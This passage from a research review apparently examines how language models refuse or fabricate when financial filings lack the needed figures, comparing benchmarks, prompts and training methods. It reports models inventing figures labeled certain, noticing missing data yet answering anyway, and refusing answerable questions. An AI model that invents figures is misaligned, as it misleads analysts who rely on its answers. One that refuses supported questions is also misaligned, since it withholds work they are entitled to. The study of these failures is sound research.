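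The system proposed 33 changes, and six passed the researchers' tests. One rejected change told the model to break questions into parts, which helped on the cases it was written for but needlessly split simple questions and misdirected the search. Ma and colleagues caught this because they reran questions that the system had previously answered correctly. Anyone adding a clause to a filing prompt could run the same check.

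Nandula tested newer models on 2026 filings and found that reasoning helped most of them under a prompt that allowed "not found". Every model received this prompt, so the experiment has no comparison with a prompt that didn't permit refusal.

### An experiment that would separate the clauses

A better version of the experiment could reuse the SECQUE questions, which are public. It would include or omit each of five clauses independently: context-only, conciseness, permission to refuse, the ban on guessing and stepwise reasoning. Of the 32 possible prompts, a suitably balanced set of 16 would be enough to estimate the effect of each clause and of each pair, provided that no three clauses interact. Each model would then give 9,040 answers. The experiment would keep the wording of each clause the same throughout and drop "You must provide the correct answer".

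Each question would also need an unanswerable version, so that refusing could earn points as well as lose them. Deleting the line that contains the answer may not make a question unanswerable. If the tester removes interest expense from NVIDIA's income statement, the model can still calculate it, because net other income was 846, and subtracting interest income of 866 and other items of 237 leaves −257. The tester would have to remove enough of the surrounding figures that the model could no longer work out the answer from the page.

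The tester would label refusals before any judge compares the answers with the reference. The tester could then use a method from *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) and ask the model every refused question again, with a prompt that requires an answer. The forced answer would show whether the refusal prevented an error or gave up a correct answer. To measure judge preference, the tester could have the judge grade each answer twice, once in full and once with only the conclusion.

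The two remaining explanations predict different results on ratio questions. If models refuse because the formula isn't in the filing, adding "interest coverage = operating income / interest expense" to the context should get them to answer again. If they fail because they skip the intermediate steps, adding the formula should help much less, and asking for those steps should help even when the prompt doesn't permit refusal.

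A current reasoning model would provide another test, because it can still do its calculation in hidden thinking when a conciseness clause shortens the visible answer. If the restrictive prompt lowered performance in 2025 by cutting out the working, it should have very little effect on such a model. If it lowered performance by causing refusals, the loss could persist however long the model thinks.

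## How often models refuse when the document lacks the answer

Every SECQUE question can be answered from the supplied pages, so a refusal is always a mistake. In tests where the answer is missing, models refuse correctly from 7% of the time to nearly always. In Nandula's test on filings, small models returned "not found" for 78% to 100% of the figures that weren't on the page. Much of this variation comes from what the tester removes, since it is easier to notice that a 10-K belongs to the wrong company than that the right 10-K gives interest expense for the year but not for the quarter.

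### No filing, or the wrong one

In *Expect the Unexpected*, Kamble, Russak and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on FailSafeQA, a benchmark of 220 cases from 10-K filings. They work for Writer, which makes language models, including Palmyra-Fin, one of the 24 tested. They cut each filing to at most 25,000 tokens and had a language model write the questions. About 83% of the questions are requests for information, and the rest are requests for writing, such as a blog post based on the filing.

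Each question has two unanswerable versions. In one, the researchers left out the filing but kept the part of the prompt that introduces it, as might happen when an upload fails. In the other, they supplied a filing unrelated to the question.

A separate model, Qwen2.5-72B, graded the responses from 1 to 6, with 4 or more counting as a pass. A response to an unanswerable question passes only if it declines without attempting an answer. A response that states that the filing is missing but answers from general knowledge gets at most a 3.

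The benchmark reports two main scores:

- Robustness, R, is the share of answerable questions that a model passes in all five of their versions: as written, misspelled, shortened to search terms, reworded by someone without financial vocabulary, and with simulated scanning errors in the filing. A single failure among the five loses the question.
- Context grounding, G, is the pass rate on the unanswerable versions, averaged over the missing and the irrelevant filings.

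A combined score then weighs one against the other:

score = (1 + b²)RG / (b²G + R)

With b = 1 this is the harmonic mean of R and G, which stays close to the lower of the two. OpenAI's o3-mini has R = 0.90 and G = 0.59, so its score is 2 × 0.90 × 0.59 / (0.59 + 0.90) = 0.71. Palmyra-Fin has R = 0.83 and G = 0.80, which gives 0.81. As b gets closer to zero, the score gets closer to G, so a small b favors models that refuse well. Kamble and colleagues chose b = 0.5. These are the results for six of the models, with the scores at b = 1 calculated from the published R and G:

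| | Irrelevant filing | No filing | G | R | Score, b = 0.5 | Score, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palmyra-Fin | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| o3-mini | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

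The most robust model, o3-mini, made up an answer in 41% of the unanswerable cases. Nearly every model also did worse when given no filing than when given the wrong one, which is odd because a missing document should be easier to notice. Perhaps models treat a question without a document as one of general knowledge.

Palmyra-Fin's first place depends on b, the weighting in the combined score. At b = 1, the gap between it and Qwen2.5-32B is small enough to come from rounding. Kamble and colleagues write that they introduced the combined score because of the trade-off they saw in their results, so they didn't fix the weighting in advance. The runner-up may also have an advantage, because the judge comes from the same family of models. Palmyra-Fin's 95% on irrelevant filings is the highest in the test regardless of the weighting.

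The combined score also ignores how often evidence is missing in practice. When the questions are clear and the filings legible, o3-mini passes on 98% of answerable questions and Palmyra-Fin on 96%. Under the scoring rule for refusals with L = 4, and with every failure counted as a wrong answer, o3-mini scores 0.10 points higher per answerable question and 0.84 lower per unanswerable one. Palmyra-Fin therefore scores higher overall once more than about 11% of questions lack their evidence. Retrieval failures can easily push the share above that level. In Fin-RATE, the best search method missed the right passage more often than it found it.

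G was much lower when models were asked for a piece of writing than when they were asked a question. It fell from 0.63 to 0.27 for o3-mini and from 0.83 to 0.65 for Palmyra-Fin. Kamble and colleagues suggest first asking the model a plain question to extract the facts, and only then having it write the text.

FailSafeQA can't show how much permission to refuse would help, because it doesn't compare prompts that permit refusal with prompts that don't. The paper includes the prompts for generating and grading the questions, but refers readers to the dataset's page for the prompt given to the tested models.

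Newer models still score lower on the unanswerable versions. *FINTRUST* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reran the FailSafeQA cases on models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. Average grades were 5.6 to 5.9 on answerable questions and 3.1 to 4.5 on unanswerable ones. These averages don't show how often the models refused, because an average of 4 could come from a bare refusal every time or from an even mix of excellent refusals and invented answers.

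### The right page without its numbers

FinTrust, the benchmark Hu and colleagues introduce in the same paper, has its own test of refusal. They took 1,000 questions about financial text and tables and removed all the relevant numbers. The model could give a figure or output "None", and had to indicate whether it was certain.

Refusal rates ranged from 62% for Llama 4 to 82% for Qwen3. Models tended to refuse when uncertain, as Hu and colleagues observe, so most of the figures they invented were labeled as certain. GPT-4.1 invented a figure for 31.6% of the questions, labeling it certain for 30.3% and uncertain for 1.3%. Discarding its uncertain figures would have removed only about 4% of the invented ones, compared with 18% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

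None of these questions has an answer, so a model that always output "None" would get a perfect score, and the test can't measure false refusals. The test is also fairly easy because removing the numbers from a table leaves obvious gaps. A missing answer is harder to notice when a search misses the right page, since it usually returns another page full of plausible numbers.

### Other ways a document can fall short

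A missing figure is only one reason why a document might not support an answer. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, distinguish six. The middle column below gives their examples, and the last one adds a question of the same kind about NVIDIA:

| Problem | Example from RefusalBench | Similar question about NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The text doesn't name the CEO | Interest coverage, from a page that ends before the interest line |
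| Ambiguity | "Bat" may be an animal or sports gear | Coverage "in 2023", when fiscal 2023 ended that January |
| Contradiction | Revenue is both $10 million and $12 million | Interest expense is 257 in the statement and 275 in a note |
| False premise | A question about a "Mars division" that doesn't exist | Why coverage fell in fiscal 2024, when it rose |
| Wrong level of detail | A city's average income, from two salaries | Interest expense for one quarter, from annual figures |
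| Opinion or prediction | Which painting is more beautiful, from their dimensions | Whether coverage will hold up next year |

The benchmark starts from questions that leading models could already answer. Language models then introduced one of these problems, following 176 specific recipes. Each problem comes in three strengths. A competent model should still answer at the mildest strength, so the benchmark also measures false refusals. One half of the benchmark uses Wikipedia passages and the other uses collections of web documents. Neither half uses filings.

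More than 30 models and variants were prompted either to answer or to give a refusal code identifying the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on single passages, getting 73.0% of the required refusals correct. When the context held several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 did best with 47.4%.

These percentages understate how often the models refused, because a refusal with the wrong code counts as a failure. In single-passage cases that required a refusal, GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the time, but it named the right problem just 54.1% of the time. It also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Models that missed fewer required refusals tended to refuse more questions they should have answered (a correlation of −0.78).

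Missing information was the easiest problem for models to identify, and the wrong level of detail was nearly impossible for them to identify. Part of this difference arises because models overused the code for missing information, which raised their accuracy on cases where that code was correct. On single passages, they used it in a quarter of all responses, often when the real problem was something else.

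A wrong label could waste an analyst's time. If two parts of a filing disagree about interest expense and the model reports the figure as missing, the analyst will look for a page that is already in the document. A flat refusal is also not the best response to most of these problems. If "EBIT" is ambiguous, the model can give coverage under both definitions, and if the question has a false premise, it can point out that the ratio rose. The usual clause, "if the pages do not let you answer, say so", works well for the first row of the table but poorly for the others.

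### Exam questions with a premise removed

Some missing details are hard to notice because people in the field fill them in automatically. *RealFin* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) takes finance exam questions in English and Chinese and removes a detail needed to determine the answer, such as the accounting standard, the valuation model or the time horizon. The benchmark has 2,020 questions, including the originals, and none comes with a document.

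The abstract reports "consistent performance drops when key conditions are absent", but most of the scores on the altered questions are higher than on the originals. Thirteen of the 15 models improved in English, and ten of the 14 with Chinese results improved in Chinese. These are the percentages for six models. The "none" columns come from a third test, in which the researchers replaced the expected answer to the altered question with "none of the above":

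| | English, original | English, altered | English, "none" | Chinese, original | Chinese, altered | Chinese, "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-mini | 80.6 | 89.0 | 68.2 | 80.8 | 68.5 | 30.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 73.6 | 86.3 | 56.9 | 81.1 | 80.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 78.4 | 88.8 | 59.9 | 76.3 | 92.0 | 44.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.8 | 79.2 | 73.2 | 80.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.4 | 89.1 | 89.1 | 10.5 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
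| Fin-R1 | 54.1 | 83.7 | 84.5 | 7.6 | 73.1 | 77.1 |

An appendix explains most of the contradiction. A response to an altered question is marked correct if it matches the original answer key, even though the remaining information no longer justifies that answer. A model can therefore score well by assuming the most common accounting standard without saying so, but it gets no credit for asking which standard applies, because the prompt requires a letter and doesn't offer refusal as an option. A higher score on these questions isn't evidence of better judgment, since it may come from a lucky assumption.

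The altered questions may also be easier. A sample table in the paper includes two of them, and both seem to have definite answers. One asks which further fact is needed to calculate a consumption tax, and the other asks what a partnership needs for pass-through taxation. The format may differ too, since the original Chinese question in that table requires three letters and the altered one requires a single letter. GPT-OSS-120B's jump from 10.5% to 84.6% looks more like the effect of an easier format than of a missing premise.

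The drop that the abstract describes does appear in the third test, at least for the five general-purpose models. GPT-5.1-mini lost 21 points in English and 38 in Chinese when the expected answer became "none of the above". These models often chose a specific but unsupported answer over that option, which amounted to declining.

The results for the open reasoning models are less informative. GPT-OSS-120B and two others score the same on the altered and "none" tests to two decimal places in both languages. The same results may have been reported under both headings by mistake, which seems more likely than Dai and colleagues' explanation that the models treated the new option like any other.

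Models that picked "none of the above" often failed to identify what was missing. Fin-R1 chose it on 84.5% of the English questions but identified the missing premise on only 42.5%. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 89.1% and 20.7%. A filing prompt can guard against this by requiring the model to name what is missing. A reader can check "These pages give no interest expense for fiscal 2024" more easily than "I cannot answer."

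### Whether instructions to report gaps work

Models refuse least often when the passages fit the topic but don't contain the answer. In *EnterpriseRAG*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 983 Chinese-language cases based on 491 real user questions from the operational logs of businesses in China. The cases cover six fields, including finance, medicine, law and energy. Each prompt has about eight requirements on average, for things like format, tone and citations.

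In 227 of the cases, the supplied passages lack the evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 refused most often, at 42.7%. GPT-4.1 refused about 10% of the time and Qwen3-30B-Instruct only 6.6%. Miao and colleagues don't report refusal rates by field, so the rate for finance could differ.

Some of the prompts contain explicit rules for handling evidence, such as stating "Data Unavailable" instead of estimating, or citing both sources when two reports disagree. Miao and colleagues compared cases with and without such rules. When evidence was missing, only two of the 13 models refused significantly more often in the cases with rules, and Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse in them. In a separate set of cases with contradictory passages, all 13 models were significantly better at recognizing the conflict when the prompt had the rules.

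Their explanation is that the text contains both sides of a conflict, but nothing in it marks a gap. If the income statement gives interest expense as 257 and a note gives it as 275, a model told to look for disagreements can compare the two numbers. To report a gap, it has to read everything, judge whether what it found is enough, and keep what it read separate from what it learned in training. Judging whether the document is enough can be hard even for a person, because a reader can sometimes work out a missing figure from the other lines, as with NVIDIA's interest expense.

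The explanation is plausible, but the comparison supports it only weakly. Nobody assigned the rules at random, so the two groups contain different questions. For example, legal prompts average 3.45 requirements about evidence, while finance prompts average 1.72. The paper cites a breakdown by field as a check, but it covers a different set of cases, in which the passages are merely noisy. The category also includes requirements to cite sources. If a prompt counted as having rules because it asked for citations, the comparison would understate the effect of telling a model to report gaps.

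Both groups are also small, at 157 and 69 cases. With refusal rates of around 20%, the groups would have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to stand out from chance. If the rules raised refusals by five or ten points, the increase would usually have gone undetected.

In the clause-by-clause test of Qwen3-VL-8B, permission to refuse doubled the model's refusals of unanswerable questions but also increased false refusals. The test changed only the instruction, so it is better evidence that a refusal clause can work than EnterpriseRAG is that it can't. But it covered far fewer models, and its prompts were short. A refusal clause may have less influence when it is one of eight requirements, most of which push the model to produce a complete and well-formatted answer.

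### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Developers can also train a model to refuse. *FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues, 2026) did this for customer questions at banks, starting from Google's open model Gemma 3 12B. The training data included 17,795 examples in which the passages were on topic but insufficient and the target response was "I don't know". These made up 18% of all examples. The paper gives their share as 22%, which is their ratio to the other 80,853 examples.

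The experiments tested ratios of refusal examples from 10% to 30% in training. With too few, the model kept producing unsupported answers, and above 26% it began to refuse many questions that it could have answered. The model refused 46.5% of the test questions when it was trained on everything at once, but only 13.2% when it learned to answer with citations before refusals were introduced.

The test consisted of 258 banking questions, each with five passages. These are the main results, where answer quality is a grade from 1 to 10 by another language model:

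| | Refused | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, before training | 4.3% | 5.70 |
| FinRAG-12B | 12.0% | 6.21 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2% | 5.72 |

Katerenchuk and colleagues call the first rate unsafe and the last over-refusal, and they describe their own model as calibrated. But they don't state how many questions were unanswerable, so the refusal rates can't show whether the model is calibrated. They do report what share of refusals were correct for the variants in their training experiment. The variant trained in two stages refused 34 questions, and 56% of those refusals were correct. That makes about 19 correct refusals and 15 that withheld an answer the passages supported.

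The variant trained on everything at once refused 120 questions, about 47 of them (39%) correctly. The test must therefore have contained at least 47 unanswerable questions out of 258, or 18%, so GPT-4.1's refusal rate of 20.2% would look reasonable. The two-stage variant correctly refused no more than 40% of the unanswerable questions.

The 40% figure conflicts with another column of the same table. A variant that refused only one question scored 0.972 on a measure that combines correct answers with coverage. If it had answered 47 unanswerable questions and each of those answers had counted as wrong, it could have scored at most about 0.90. One of the two columns must measure something other than what its description suggests, so both the 40% figure and the claim of calibration are uncertain.

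The rise in the refusal rate from 4.3% to 12.0% is still the closest thing here to a comparison of prompting with training. FinRAG-12B's prompt already tells the model to rely only on the sources and to reply "I don't know" if none is relevant. If Gemma received the same instruction before training, as seems likely, the instruction alone produced 11 refusals and the training added about 20. Without knowing how many of Gemma's refusals were correct, it isn't clear how many of the added refusals were improvements.

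Other training methods can also affect refusal. Muhamed and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo 2, an open model, at several sizes. One was trained only on example responses, and the other was also trained on pairs of better and worse responses. The second version was better at refusing at every size, by a factor of 3.4 at 7 billion parameters, but the largest model trained this way still got only 19.3% of refusals right.

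An analyst who uses someone else's model can change only the prompt, and FinRAG-12B's wording could be improved for filings. It permits "I don't know" when none of the sources is "relevant", but in the hard cases the sources are relevant and still lack the answer. For example, an income statement that omits interest expense is relevant to a question about interest coverage. A prompt for filings should make refusal depend on whether every figure the answer needs is in the pages or can be worked out from them.

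## Whether reasoning makes models more or less ready to refuse

A model that works in steps can check whether the pages contain every figure it needs. Suppose NVIDIA's income statement breaks off just after the line for interest income. The model writes the formula for interest coverage, copies operating income of 32,972, then looks for interest expense. It may find that the figure is missing and refuse, where a model that answered directly would have guessed. But the half-finished calculation may also lead it to continue without the figure. It could fill in the 257 it learned in training, or use the 866 of interest income from the line above and report a ratio of 38.1.

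Reasoning sometimes makes models more ready to refuse and sometimes less. The effect depends partly on whether a prompt asks for the steps or a developer has trained the model to reason before every answer. This training usually rewards right answers to answerable problems, so it may also change how willing the model is to refuse.

In the clause-by-clause test of Qwen3-VL-8B, adding a request for reasoning steps to a prompt that already permitted refusal led the model to refuse more unanswerable questions and fewer answerable ones. Without that permission, the model answered more than half of the unanswerable questions, whether or not the prompt asked for steps.

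### Refusal after reasoning training

The results for models trained to reason are mostly worse. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions lack a necessary detail, some rest on a false premise, and some have no known answer. Several datasets supply a passage, but none uses company filings. The benchmark counts a response as a refusal even if it only expresses doubt or points out what is missing.

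The researchers isolated the effect of reasoning training by comparing two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. They compared DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models refused unanswerable questions 24% less on average. Refusals fell even in math and science, where the training had improved accuracy. However, the 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models from early 2025.

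Longer reasoning didn't help models refuse either. As the limit on s1.1's reasoning rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, while its refusals stayed flat on one set of math problems and fell on another. R1 Distill showed the same trend, and results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. s1.1 had to stop reasoning and give a final answer at each limit, so it may have given some answers before it finished checking.

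Checkpoints from the training of another model, Tülu 3, suggest when refusal weakens. Refusals generally improved as the model learned from example responses and then from human preferences, but fell in the last stage, which rewarded answers that software could verify. That fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues about grading, since such a reward gives nothing for a justified refusal. But the reward can't be the whole explanation, because refusals had already dropped sharply in the first stage when the supplied context lacked a key detail, the closest case to a filing without the needed figure.

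A system prompt that described when to refuse made both ordinary and reasoning models refuse more often, without significantly lowering the share of refusals that were justified. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that the prompt fixes how the models reason about uncertainty, but correct refusals may be enough for an analyst.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on math problems that lacked necessary information or had some other flaw. Their prompt, which closely resembles a filing prompt, asked for step-by-step reasoning, confined the model to the information provided, and told it to reply "I don't know" if that wasn't enough. In the main test, five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters refused only 17% to 54% of the unanswerable problems. On the rest, they either invented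 the missing detail or kept repeating the same reasoning until they ran out of tokens. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer.

The researchers then interrupted the failed attempts at intervals and asked for an immediate answer. More than half of the circular attempts produced a correct refusal at some point, as did a notable share of those that ended in an invented answer, though repeated interruptions give a model many chances to say "I don't know". The models also often gave the right reason when asked why the problem was unanswerable, but that question reveals that the problem has no answer.

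A second test avoids both problems. Liu and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activations whether a problem was answerable. By the end of the reasoning, most of the classifiers were right more than 80% of the time. The activations therefore contained information about whether the problem was answerable, though the model didn't necessarily use it.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, put numbers on the two parts of the failure. Their detection rate is the share of unanswerable questions for which the written reasoning recognizes that something is missing. A second rate measures how often the model refuses once it has recognized this. If every refusal follows a detection, as it did in 200 refusals that people checked, then

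refusal rate = detection rate × refusal rate after detection

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B noticed the gap on 45.3% of the questions and refused to answer 41.1% of those, for an overall refusal rate of 18.6%. It noticed the gap but answered anyway on 26.7% of the questions, and never mentioned the gap on the other 54.7%. Even if it had refused every time it noticed the gap, its refusal rate would have risen only to 45.3%. For this model, at least, failing to notice the gap was a bigger problem than failing to act on it, although the paper emphasizes the latter.

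### Making the model rule before it solves

Gu and colleagues propose a remedy called Judge-Then-Solve. The model first reviews the information the question supplies, checks whether it is enough, and writes a verdict of "answerable" or "unanswerable". If the verdict is "unanswerable", the model must stop reasoning and refuse. Otherwise it goes on to solve the problem.

In training, the model first imitates 1,091 examples in this format. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model's own attempts for using the right format, giving a final response that matches the verdict, and reaching the right outcome. For outcome, a correct answer or a justified refusal earns 1 point, any wrong answer earns 0, and a false refusal loses 1. A small adjustment for length favors shorter reasoning when the model wrongly answers an unanswerable question, and longer reasoning when it fails an answerable one.

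These rewards imply a threshold. Let q be the probability that a question is answerable, and suppose the model can solve every answerable question. Answering then earns q on average, and refusing earns (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q. Refusing pays only if

1 − 2q > q, which means q < 1/3

So the model should refuse only if it is more than two-thirds sure that information is missing. An analyst for whom a wrong figure does four times as much harm as a right one does good would want the model to lean toward refusing, and to answer only when it is more than 80% sure. A developer training a model for filings would need to penalize wrong answers instead of scoring them 0.

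The researchers tested the method on unanswerable and answerable questions in math, history, science and medicine. "Outcome reward" in the table means reinforcement learning on similar questions without the verdict, and "prompt only" means an instruction to check first whether the necessary information is available. The numbers are percentages:

| | Noticed the gap | Refused unanswerable | Answered answerable | Correct on answerable |
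|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-14B, original | 45.3 | 18.6 | 100.0 | 91.8 |
| Prompt only | 56.5 | 52.7 | 99.6 | 89.1 |
| Outcome reward | 64.7 | 52.7 | 99.4 | 90.3 |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7 | 88.5 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking, original | 52.9 | 21.1 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| Prompt only | 72.8 | 65.8 | 98.8 | 94.0 |
| Outcome reward | 69.4 | 63.6 | 99.0 | 96.1 |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9 | 72.4 | 94.7 | 93.4 |

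With Judge-Then-Solve, both models refused more than 99% of the time after detecting a gap, but the format requires a refusal after a verdict of "unanswerable". The overall refusal rate is therefore the better measure. It improved far more for DeepSeek than for Qwen, which detected no more gaps than it did with the prompt alone.

With Judge-Then-Solve, DeepSeek wrongly refused 7.6% of answerable questions and Qwen 5.3%, while the original models refused none. Whether the method is still worth using depends on how often information is missing. If the "correct" column counts all answerable questions, and a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, Judge-Then-Solve scores higher than the original Qwen once more than about 5% of questions are unanswerable. In retrieval from filings, the share is probably well above that.

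The prompt-only rows are more useful to anyone who can't retrain a model. A short instruction to check before answering more than doubled refusals for one model and tripled them for the other, and false refusals were about 1% or less. Correct answers fell by 2.7 and 3.5 points.

### Rewarding shorter reasoning

If models notice a gap early and then reason past it, a developer could reward them for stopping. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that models needed at most about a quarter of their written reasoning to identify the missing information. The researchers' reward is

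0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k) / n

where accuracy is 1 for a right answer or a justified refusal and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the first sentence that identifies missing information. If a model mentions the missing interest expense in sentence 10 and refuses after sentence 40, it earns 0.625. If it refuses after sentence 12, it earns 0.917.

Training four small reasoning models this way raised their refusals of unanswerable questions by 14.7% on average according to the abstract, or 17.5 points according to the results section. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points. A cruder reward that only penalized length lowered accuracy by 9 points.

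The third reward in the comparison was for accuracy alone. It also improved refusal, though accuracy fell by 2 points, and it barely shortened the reasoning. On unanswerable questions, the average length fell from 1,261 tokens to 1,170, compared with 591 under the new reward. Long reasoning therefore doesn't in itself prevent a model from refusing. All three rewards were used with training data in which about 60% of the questions were unanswerable, and that probably accounts for much of the improvement in refusal.

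### Training on a single example

*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) got a similar improvement by training on one unanswerable question, about the cost of a payphone call whose opening rate is missing. In each round, the model writes 32 attempts. A frozen copy of the model reads each attempt with an added instruction to answer if the question is answerable and abstain if it isn't. Training shifts the first model's word choices toward the copy's. After ten rounds, the model behaves somewhat as if the instruction were always in its prompt.

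Qwen3-8B correctly handled 47.8% of unanswerable questions with no instruction, 78.7% with the instruction and 85.9% after the training. Its false refusal rates were 0%, 0% and 2.6%, respectively. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, did better with the instruction than with the training.

Training mainly changed how often Qwen3-4B answered after detecting that information was missing. Before training, it detected missing information in nearly four out of five unanswerable cases, but still answered in 42.7% of those. After training, that figure fell to 4.5%. A classifier using the model's internal state could tell answerable from unanswerable questions equally well before and after training. The detection rate is much higher than the 45% to 53% that Gu and colleagues found, perhaps because the models, questions and graders differ.

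The choice of example seems to matter more than the title suggests. Li and Gu trained Qwen3-4B on six other unanswerable questions, chosen from the top, middle and bottom of a ranking by how much the instruction changed the model's output. The four from the top and middle gave overall accuracies of 81.7% to 83.9%, about the same as the 81.9% from the instruction alone, and the two from the bottom gave no real improvement. The payphone question gave 86.6%, although it ranked 541st of 599. Restoring the missing rate removed the benefit entirely, which is good evidence that the model learns from the gap.

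### Checking answerability in a filing prompt

*Hierarchical Retrieval with Evidence Curation for Open-Domain Financial Question Answering* (Choe, Kim and Jung, 2025) describes a version of judging before solving for filings. Its system searches 145,897 SEC filings, and after each search a small model assesses whether the retrieved passages are enough to answer the question. If they aren't, the model generates a description of what is missing and a new query. GPT-4o generates the final answer.

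The paper illustrates this with a question about the change in Adobe's operating income from fiscal 2015 to fiscal 2016. The first search found 903,095 for 2015. After the check showed that the 2016 figure was missing, a second search found 1,493,602. The paper marks an answer of 46% as correct, but those two figures give an increase of 65.4%, so a check for missing evidence doesn't guarantee a right answer.

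When the check returns "unanswerable", this system searches again instead of refusing. After three rounds, GPT-4o answers with whatever the system has found, so the results can't show whether the check would improve refusals. Accuracy was 42.4% with the full system and 36.7% without the stage that contains the check, but that stage also filters passages and runs the extra searches. It would be easy to change the last step to give an analyst the system's description of the missing information.

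The output order could also be better. The prompt puts the verdict before the missing information, so the model commits to a verdict before writing any reasoning about the evidence. Judge-Then-Solve puts the audit first.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a Google study, defines a context as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. The study prompts Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge this by listing the smaller questions it would have to settle, including hidden assumptions and any arithmetic, and answering them one at a time before giving a verdict. The model agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 cases when the prompt included one worked example, and on 87% without the example.

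Judging whether the context was sufficient was easier than acting on that judgment. When people had labeled the context insufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 50.0% of the time and answered wrongly 40.4% of the time, while GPT-4o refused 61.5% of the time and answered wrongly 15.4% of the time. These percentages come from only about 52 cases. Models also refused less often when given passages. In one comparison, Gemini refused every question when it had no passages and only 18.6% when it had some. The study prompted all the models to reason step by step, so it doesn't show how they would have behaved without that prompt.

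Joren and colleagues advise against refusing every time the check returns "insufficient", because the models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. They combined the check's result with the model's own confidence, which made the answers it gave more accurate, by up to 10% in some settings. The case against refusing is weaker under a context-only instruction, because the model should withhold even a right answer if it depends on memory.

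Filings would still need a more careful definition of sufficient context. Under the study's definition, a context can count as insufficient if the question requires specialized knowledge that the context doesn't provide. Read strictly, that would make interest coverage unanswerable from almost any 10-K, since the filing doesn't give the formula. The study also includes a checker that uses less compute. It splits long contexts into 1,600-token chunks and checks whether any single chunk is sufficient, so it could miss a ratio whose two figures are on different pages.

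For the NVIDIA question, a prompt could have the model name the figures the formula requires, find each one with its column heading and unit, and calculate only after stating whether any figure is missing and can't be worked out from the rest. None of these studies used filings to compare this order of steps with simply permitting the model to refuse.

### Why some reasoning models refuse more

Reasoning training doesn't always reduce refusals. In EnterpriseRAG, the test on Chinese business documents, Miao and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen3-235B on questions whose passages lacked the evidence. The thinking version refused about 28% of the time and the ordinary version about 10%, a difference of 18.1 points. Even 28% is a poor rate for these questions, and the ordinary version's rate was already so low that it had little room to fall.

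The type of task could explain part of the conflict. If a math problem is missing a number, a model may assume one and carry on, while a set of passages gives it something to check the question against. But working from documents isn't enough to make a reasoning model cautious. In *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (2025), which used business documents and a method that alternates written reasoning and searches, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized 63.66% of the unanswerable questions and o4-mini only 6.01%. On FailSafeQA, which uses 10-Ks, o3-mini refused more reliably than GPT-4o, but DeepSeek-R1 refused less reliably.

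Prompts have a large effect on how often a model refuses, as the untrained models in the Judge-Then-Solve and payphone experiments show. A format with a designated response for missing figures may also help, and could be one reason even small models in Filing-Evidence usually returned "not found" when they should. Prompts seem less able to explain why reasoning helps in one study and hurts in another. Tsvilodub and colleagues warned their models that information might be missing and told them to abstain if it was. Across six pairs of models, the reasoning versions still showed a wider gap between performance on answerable and unanswerable questions. Part of that gap may come from better answers rather than fewer refusals.

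That leaves differences in training between generations of models. The AbstentionBench pairs date from early 2025, when outside teams and developers were adding reasoning to existing models by training them on data that mostly had definite answers. Later developers may have included more questions that a model should refuse. But the six pairs that Tsvilodub and colleagues tested include a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from the same series as the large one in EnterpriseRAG, so a newer generation can't be the whole explanation either. Size may also matter. Larger models refused more in the tests by Liu and colleagues, although Kirichenko and colleagues found that size had almost no effect among ordinary models.

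Differences in training seem the most likely cause, but no study has varied the training, the task and the prompt separately. Most of the models tested are also small or date from 2025. An analyst choosing a model today would learn more from running the same filing questions with thinking on and off, both with and without the necessary figures in the document, than from these studies.

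## Tests of whether written reasoning produced the answer

When a model writes that a figure is missing and then answers anyway, researchers studying refusal often conclude that it detected the gap and ignored it. This conclusion depends on the written reasoning being an accurate record of what the model detected. Researchers have tested such records by changing the prompt, the reasoning steps or the wording of the question, but mostly with exam questions and math problems rather than filings.

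### Why a plausible explanation proves little

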